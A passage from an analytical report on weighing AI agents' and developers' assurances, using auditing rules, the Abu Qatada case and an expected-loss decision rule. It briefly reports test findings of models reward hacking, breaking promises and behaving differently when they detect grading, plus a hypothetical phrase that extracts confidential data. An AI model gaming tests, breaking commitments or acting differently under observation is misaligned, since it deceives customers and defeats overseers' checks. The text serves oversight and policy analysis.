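The calculation also applies only to conditions like those of the test. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements in the effort game but broke 62% in the game where one player had to make a sacrifice, so testing only the first game would have led to a badly inflated estimate of its reliability in the second. A bank relying on an agent's promise of confidentiality should test the agent with people who give plausible reasons for disclosing the information, as well as with people who simply ask for it.

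Those 1,000 announcements are also weaker evidence than they look. They came from only 20 games, and announcements within a game are not independent because the players react to one another. If each game counts as one observation, up to 14% of such games could still contain a broken announcement. A similar caution applies to the security company Gray Swan's tests of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The difference is too large to ignore, but the 0.8% comes from only 25 scenarios, and repeating them would not show how the model behaves in others.

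A clean record also means less if the agent can recognise a test, and Digital Applied reports that Fable 5 acts differently when it detects that it is being graded. Suppose an agent recognises 270 of 300 trials as tests and keeps its promise in those only because it recognises them. Only the other 30 are informative, so its failure rate in real use could be as high as 9.5%. If it recognises all 300, the tests provide no evidence about how it behaves with customers. Testers can reduce the problem by hiding their trials among real dealings, as shops do when they send anonymous customers to check on staff.

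Copies of an agent also tend to fail together. A trick that fools one of a company's 1,000 clerks will probably not fool all the rest, but a trick that fools one of 1,000 copies of an agent under the same instructions may work on nearly every copy. Suppose a certain phrase always makes the agent reveal confidential information, and one customer in 1,000 happens to use it. A test of 300 ordinary conversations would have a 74% chance of missing the flaw. If someone then published the phrase, the failure rate could jump from 0.1% to the share of customers who chose to use it.

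Test results go out of date when anything about the agent changes. OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 29 September, less than a month after the model's release, about always-on agents called "dots" that run on the model. Tests of the model as a chatbot would not cover an agent that keeps working when nobody is writing to it. A customer that relies on its own tests should ask the operator to announce changes to the model, instructions or tools, and should retest after each one.

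### When to look to the operator

A counterparty that has recently tested the same version of an agent under similar conditions can rely on the agent alone if a failure would do little harm and be easy to notice. A shop could let a supplier's agent arrange routine deliveries on this basis. If a delivery fails to arrive, the shop finds out the same day and can order elsewhere.

When an agent makes a statement about the operator's money, policies or records, the customer should consider whether the operator will honor it. The agent can't pay a refund or delete a transcript on its own authority, however reliably it has answered similar questions. For a small sum, a saved copy of the answer may be enough, as Moffatt's screenshot was in Moffatt v. Air Canada. For a large sum, the customer should ask a person with authority to confirm the answer in writing before acting. If the operator refuses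 to confirm what its agent promised, the customer has good reason not to rely on the promise.

A customer should get a contract with the operator when a promise has to last longer than the agent might. An agent that promises confidentiality for five years may be running on a different model within months, with no record of the promise, but the contract would still bind the operator. The contract should state that the operator accepts its agents' promises as its own, or list the kinds it doesn't accept so that the customer knows which to ignore.

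Sometimes the customer can't hold any operator responsible for an agent's assurances. The agent may be using a false name, or its operator may be anonymous, bankrupt or beyond the reach of any court the customer could use. The customer should then deal only on terms that don't depend on those assurances, such as payment before delivery, and should not tell the agent anything confidential.

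## How to set the weight: tests from auditing and the courts, and a decision rule

Auditors have to rely partly on what a company's managers tell them, and judges sometimes have to decide whether to trust a foreign government's promise. Both have written rules for these judgments. A customer or regulator can use the questions in those rules to judge how likely a developer's assurance is to be true, then compare the likely cost of being wrong with the cost of checking.

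### What auditors do with managers' statements

International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 580 covers written representations, in which a company's managers confirm facts to the auditor, for example that they have handed over all relevant information. FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580* (2009) requires auditors to obtain these statements but doesn't let them treat the statements as sufficient evidence on their own. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 580* (2022) has the same rule. Even a reliable statement doesn't reduce the amount of other evidence the auditor has to collect.

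The auditor needs the statement because no search of a company's files can show that no other file exists. Asking for the statement in writing may also make managers think harder, and a refusal or a change of wording may alert the auditor to a problem. The auditor asks people who are responsible for the matter and know about it. New managers must answer for the whole period under audit, including the months before they arrived.

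If a statement conflicts with other evidence, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Investigate further to try to resolve the conflict.
2. If that fails, reconsider the managers' competence, integrity, ethical values and diligence.
3. Decide how far this undermines everything else the managers have said, and the audit evidence in general.
4. If the statements are unreliable, consider what that means for the audit opinion. If the auditor seriously doubts the managers' integrity, or they refuse to confirm that they have met their basic responsibilities, the auditor must decline to give an opinion at all.

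Suppose a developer tells a bank that its test systems have no internet connection, but a network log shows traffic leaving one of them. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an approved software update. If the developer can't provide one, the bank should also doubt what it says about monitoring and data protection. If such evidence would contradict 2% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.1. A bank that was 80% confident the developer is careful should then be about 29% confident, and should use that lower figure when judging the developer's other assurances.

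For statements about intentions, the FRC text suggests looking at whether the company has carried out its plans before, why it chose this plan, whether it can carry the plan out, and whether anything else the auditor has found contradicts it. People judging AI developers could easily overlook ability. A developer may sincerely promise to halt training, but owe data centres such large fixed payments that it couldn't afford to stop for long.

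An auditor can inspect the company's books, so the managers' statements only have to fill gaps. A hospital that buys an AI model may have only the developer's statements, and an auditor would not approve a set of accounts based on statements alone.

### How a court weighed one government's promise to another

Britain wanted to deport the preacher Omar Othman, better known as Abu Qatada, to Jordan, where he faced a retrial on terrorism charges. Jordan promised in writing not to ill-treat him. In Othman v. United Kingdom (2012), the European Court of Human Rights had to decide whether this promise removed the real risk of torture. It held that assurances are not enough in themselves, and that a court must examine whether they would protect the person in practice.

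Paragraph 189 of the judgment lists eleven factors to consider. Some of them apply only to torture or human rights treaties, but these also suit AI developers:

| Factor | What the court found about Jordan | Question for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the assurance specific or vague? | The memorandum was specific and comprehensive | Which tests, which models and by what date? |
| Who gave it, and can they bind the state? | Officials with authority, backed by the king | Did someone with authority over the matter sign it, and could a successor cancel it? |
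| Will local authorities follow it? | Senior officials of the intelligence service supported it | Have the staff and subcontractors who must carry it out agreed to it? |
| What is the past record? | Torture was widespread, but relations with Britain had long been strong | Has the developer kept similar promises when that was costly? |
| Can anyone check compliance? | A local organisation could visit him, though it had little experience of such work | Who can see the evidence, and can they publish what they find? |

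The court accepted Jordan's assurances about ill-treatment, despite the country's record. It still blocked the deportation because there was a real risk that the Jordanian trial would use evidence obtained by torturing other people. British courts had rejected some assurances. A UK government review of the deportation policy lists a ruling on assurances from Colonel Gaddafi's Libya among the government's defeats.

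The first item on the court's list is whether the judges have seen the terms. An outsider can't apply any of the other tests to secret terms. Fortune (2026) reports that the terms of the White House's vetting are private, so if a developer tells a hospital that its model passed, the hospital can't tell what the model had to do.

### Critics who would give some assurances no weight

Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the legal charity JUSTICE intervened in the Othman case to argue against relying on such assurances. They pointed out that torturers work in secret and that prisoners may be afraid to speak frankly to monitors. They also argued that neither government has a reason to reveal a breach, since the receiving government would be admitting wrongdoing and the deporting government would be endangering its future deportations.

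The judges refused to adopt a general ban on relying on assurances. They agreed with a British judge that it would be paradoxical if needing to ask for an assurance meant that nobody could rely on it. But they accepted that in rare cases the situation in a country may be so bad that its assurances deserve no weight.

Some critics take a similar view of the Joint Commitment. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall objects that companies can define safety on their own terms (Nautilus, *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*). Wheeler also criticises letting companies decide the scope of their own oversight (*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, 2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing that companies could choose to stop being "morally bound" (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, 2026).

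These critics are right about the signature itself if a careless developer would sign as readily as a careful one. But the company might also promise to complete ten named tests by March and let an evaluator publish the results. A careless developer would risk more than a careful one by making that promise, so it deserves some weight even if no court would enforce it.

The human rights groups' point about incentives applies most strongly when exposing a breach would also hurt the checker. An institute that criticises a developer, for example, could lose access to it.

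### When to rely on an assurance without checking

A recipient may have good reason to believe an assurance and still be wise to check it. Let *p* be the recipient's belief that the assurance is true, *L* the loss if the recipient relies on it and it is false, and *K* the cost of a reliable check. Relying without checking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*. A check costs *K*, but lets the recipient avoid the loss. The recipient should therefore rely without checking only if

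(1 − *p*)*L* < *K*

This is the same as requiring *p* to be more than 1 − *K*/*L*. If *p* is 0.9 and *K* is 5, a possible loss of 100 calls for a check, because the expected loss from relying is 10. With larger losses, the recipient needs to be much more certain:

| Loss if the assurance is false (*L*) | Expected loss at *p* = 0.9 | Belief needed to skip a check costing 5 | Likelihood ratio needed to get there from 90% |
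|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 75% | None, since 90% is already enough |
| 100 | 10 | 95% | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 99.5% | 22 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 99.95% | 222 |

In the last row, the odds have to rise from 9 to 1,999, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 222. For an assurance to reach that ratio, fewer than one careless developer in 222 could be willing to give it, even if every careful developer would. An assurance that 95% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones would give has a ratio of only 9.5. It would raise the belief from 90% to about 98.8% and leave an expected loss of about 116, so the recipient should still pay 5 for a check.

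The check has to be likely enough to catch a false assurance to justify its cost. If it would catch only 40% of false assurances, it saves an average of 4 when *L* is 100 and *p* is 0.9, which is less than its cost. A friendly auditor's one-week visit might not be worth its cost even if it is cheap.

Together, recipients can often afford a check that none of them could afford alone. Suppose 1,000 customers each face an expected loss of 10, and an audit would cost 2,000. No customer would pay for it alone, but splitting the bill would cost each of them only 2. CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* reports that each company has committed at least $1 billion over five years to building capacity to evaluate frontier models. Their combined commitment averages at least $400 million a year, far more than a hospital could spend on checking one supplier. But the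 hospital can benefit from this work only if the evaluators publish their findings.

### When nobody can check

Sometimes no check exists at any price, and the recipient has to choose between relying on the assurance and refusing to go ahead. Let *B* be the benefit of going ahead if the assurance is true. Refusing gives up that benefit, so the recipient should go ahead only if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*

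A recipient who is 90% sure of an assurance should risk losing 100 only for a benefit of more than about 11, and 10,000 only for a benefit of more than about 1,111.

Even a modest assurance can change this decision. If *B* is 20 and *L* is 100, the recipient should go ahead if their belief is above 83%. Someone who starts at 80% should refuse, but an assurance with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 would raise their belief to 90%, which is enough to go ahead.

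The recipient may also be able to limit the activity, which helps if the limit removes much more of the danger than of the benefit. Suppose a hospital is 90% sure that a developer protects patient data. Using the model for everything would bring a benefit of 20 if the developer does and a loss of 1,000 if it doesn't, for an expected loss of 82. Using it half as much for every task would only halve the expected loss, to 41. But if the hospital uses the model only to draft letters that contain no medical details, the benefit might be 12 and the possible loss 30, for an expected gain of 7.8.

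Many people can't refuse any risk a model poses. A foreign government or a member of the public may be exposed to it whether or not they believe the developer. The weight they give an assurance can affect only what they spend on their own protection and what laws they ask for.

### A promise not to train on a customer's data

Suppose a law firm wants to use an AI model to summarise documents, and the developer promises not to train on them. The firm would learn almost nothing from "We take confidentiality seriously". "We will not use your files, your questions or the model's answers to train any model" is much better, though the firm should ask about exceptions, such as conversations that staff review for safety or answers that users rate. The promise should be in a contract signed by someone with authority to bind the developer, and it should cover any subcontractor that stores the documents.

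The firm can't watch the developer's training runs, but it could put an invented phrase in its documents and later try to get new models to repeat it. If one did, that would be strong evidence of a breach. A negative result would prove little, because models can't always repeat text they were trained on.

The developer has reasons to keep its word. It has probably made the same promise to thousands of customers, so it could lose many of them over one breach. The FTC could also treat a breach as deception, and penalties can go beyond fines. In 2021 the FTC made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had built with users' photos, after accusing it of misleading those users.

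Suppose these reasons make the firm 95% confident in the promise. It could avoid relying on it by running an open-weight model on its own computers, for an extra cost of 5. This would prevent the loss just as a check would, so its cost can take the place of *K*. For routine documents with a possible loss of 40, the expected loss is 2, so the firm can rely on the promise. For plans for a secret takeover, with a possible loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 50, so the firm should keep those on its own computers.

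### A promise to notify a government of incidents

A promise to report "serious incidents" lets the developer decide what is serious, whom to tell and when. A government should ask for a definition, a named contact and a deadline. The executive who knows the ministers may not be the person who has to send the warning, as OpenAI's late notice of the Medicare breach showed. The head of security should therefore sign the promise too. The European Court similarly gave weight to the Jordanian intelligence service's support for the country's assurances.

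A promise like this matters only if an incident happens, so the government has to include the chance of one in the calculation. Suppose there is a 10% chance in a given year that a developer's agent will break into an agency's network, and that the agency would lose 1,000 if nobody warned it. If the agency is 95% confident of a warning, the expected loss is 0.10 × 0.05 × 1,000, or 5. Extra monitoring that would catch any such break-in but costs 15 would not be worth buying for this purpose.

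But a developer can report only the incidents it notices. If it notices 60% of incidents and reports 95% of those, the agency will hear about only 57%. The expected loss is then 43, so the monitoring is worth buying. The monitoring would also catch other intruders. If a developer is honest but detects incidents poorly, its reports may therefore be less useful to the agency than the agency's own equipment.

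The government could borrow an idea from auditors and ask the developer to confirm in a signed statement every three months that it has reported every incident it knows about. The government would learn more from a refusal to sign than from silence. It could also compare the statements with reports from victims and other governments. Krishnan reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, urged companies and the federal government at the same Senate hearing to disclose more about incidents involving unwanted agent behaviour. Public disclosures would give every government more to compare.

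### A promise to stop development at a danger threshold

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) shows how specific a safety framework can make a promise to stop. In its example, a model triggers the safeguards if it can give someone a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. That person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

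This threshold is specific on paper but hard to test. Testing it directly would involve making a weapon, so developers mostly give models easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. Anthropic found that a good score on these tasks can't settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. A developer could honestly believe that its model hasn't reached the threshold when an outside expert thinks it has. Karnofsky suggests leaving a margin, so that the safeguards are required when a model seems to be getting close.

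He also suggests that early promises could have an escape clause that lets a developer abandon them if a rival that has made no such promise is close to building a more capable model. This could greatly reduce the chance that the promise leads to a stop. If an outsider is 90% sure the developer would stop when the clause doesn't apply, but thinks there is a 70% chance it will apply, that chance is only 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%.

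The promise also does poorly on the other tests. A chief executive can't bind a future board by announcing a policy, and several developers have already weakened or withdrawn promises to pause. Embedded evaluators can confirm that a developer ran its tests, but nobody can inspect a decision it hasn't made yet. The possible loss is also enormous. Even if a check existed and cost 500, with a possible loss of 1,000,000 you would need to be 99.95% certain of the promise to skip the check.

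Governments should therefore not rely on this promise to protect them from a catastrophe, and few people could protect themselves by refusing to deal with the developer. A government could seek the legal power to halt a model, or require an independent assessor's approval before training continues. Until then, it can give more weight to the developer's statements about the present, such as which tests it has run and how close its models came to the threshold, if evaluators can confirm them.

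Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these promises and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president. He still thinks voluntary commitments alone are unlikely to keep the risks low, and sees them mainly as a way to learn what regulations would work.

### Whether credit for promises delays a law

In 2024 the non-profit Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* argued that developers could break their safety frameworks without serious repercussions and that campaigners should put more effort into binding law. One reader found this discouraging and replied that companies have less reason to make a commitment if critics immediately treat it as meaningless and ask for another. The reader added that large organisations find it easier to create teams and procedures than to change them, so a practice may outlast the original enthusiasm.

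This is a good argument for rewarding developers that keep their promises, but not for rewarding them when they sign. Suppose a promise costs 20 to keep, and outsiders' approval is worth 50 to the developer:

| When outsiders give their approval | Developer's gain if it keeps the promise | Developer's gain if it breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as it signs | 30 | 50 |
| Only after evidence that it kept the promise | 30 | 0 |
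| Never | −20 | 0 |

The developer has a reason to keep its word only in the middle row. If people praise every pledge or dismiss every pledge, the developer is better off breaking its promise.

Voluntary promises can also prepare the way for law. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that safety practices early airlines adopted voluntarily later became the basis of federal rules. California's SB 53 made safety frameworks a legal duty for large developers little more than two years after Anthropic published the first one. But Wildeford warns that aviation had decades to develop its standards, while AI changes much faster and a catastrophe might leave no second chance.

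Opponents of the Joint Commitment fear that it will replace legislation. *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the White House meeting, has called for voluntary commitments, while other members of Congress have introduced bills. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap and notes that Trump still opposes federal legislation. Two days after the signing, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican objection had blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill.

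The accord can't have caused all of this delay, because *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on the morning of the signing that negotiations had already stalled. The accord could still make the talks harder to revive, because opponents of a bill can now point to the companies' promises. The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in NEPM, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). That wording doesn't commit them to supporting a law, so their support for a particular bill would be better evidence that they want one.

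Even if companies keep every promise, their promises don't cover developers that made none. The Cato Institute, which likes the accord, asks what would happen if a new frontier developer chose not to follow it. Courts might hold that developer to the same standard, but that would take time. A legislator who believes the six signatories can therefore still want a law to cover developers that haven't signed.

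Refusing to rely on an assurance can also lead to a better one. After the European Court blocked Abu Qatada's deportation, Britain and Jordan agreed a treaty with stronger protection against the use of evidence obtained by torture, and Britain deported him in 2013. The court had given its reasons, so the two governments knew what they had to fix. A regulator that rejects a developer's promise because it lacks a deadline or a named person responsible should tell the developer why.
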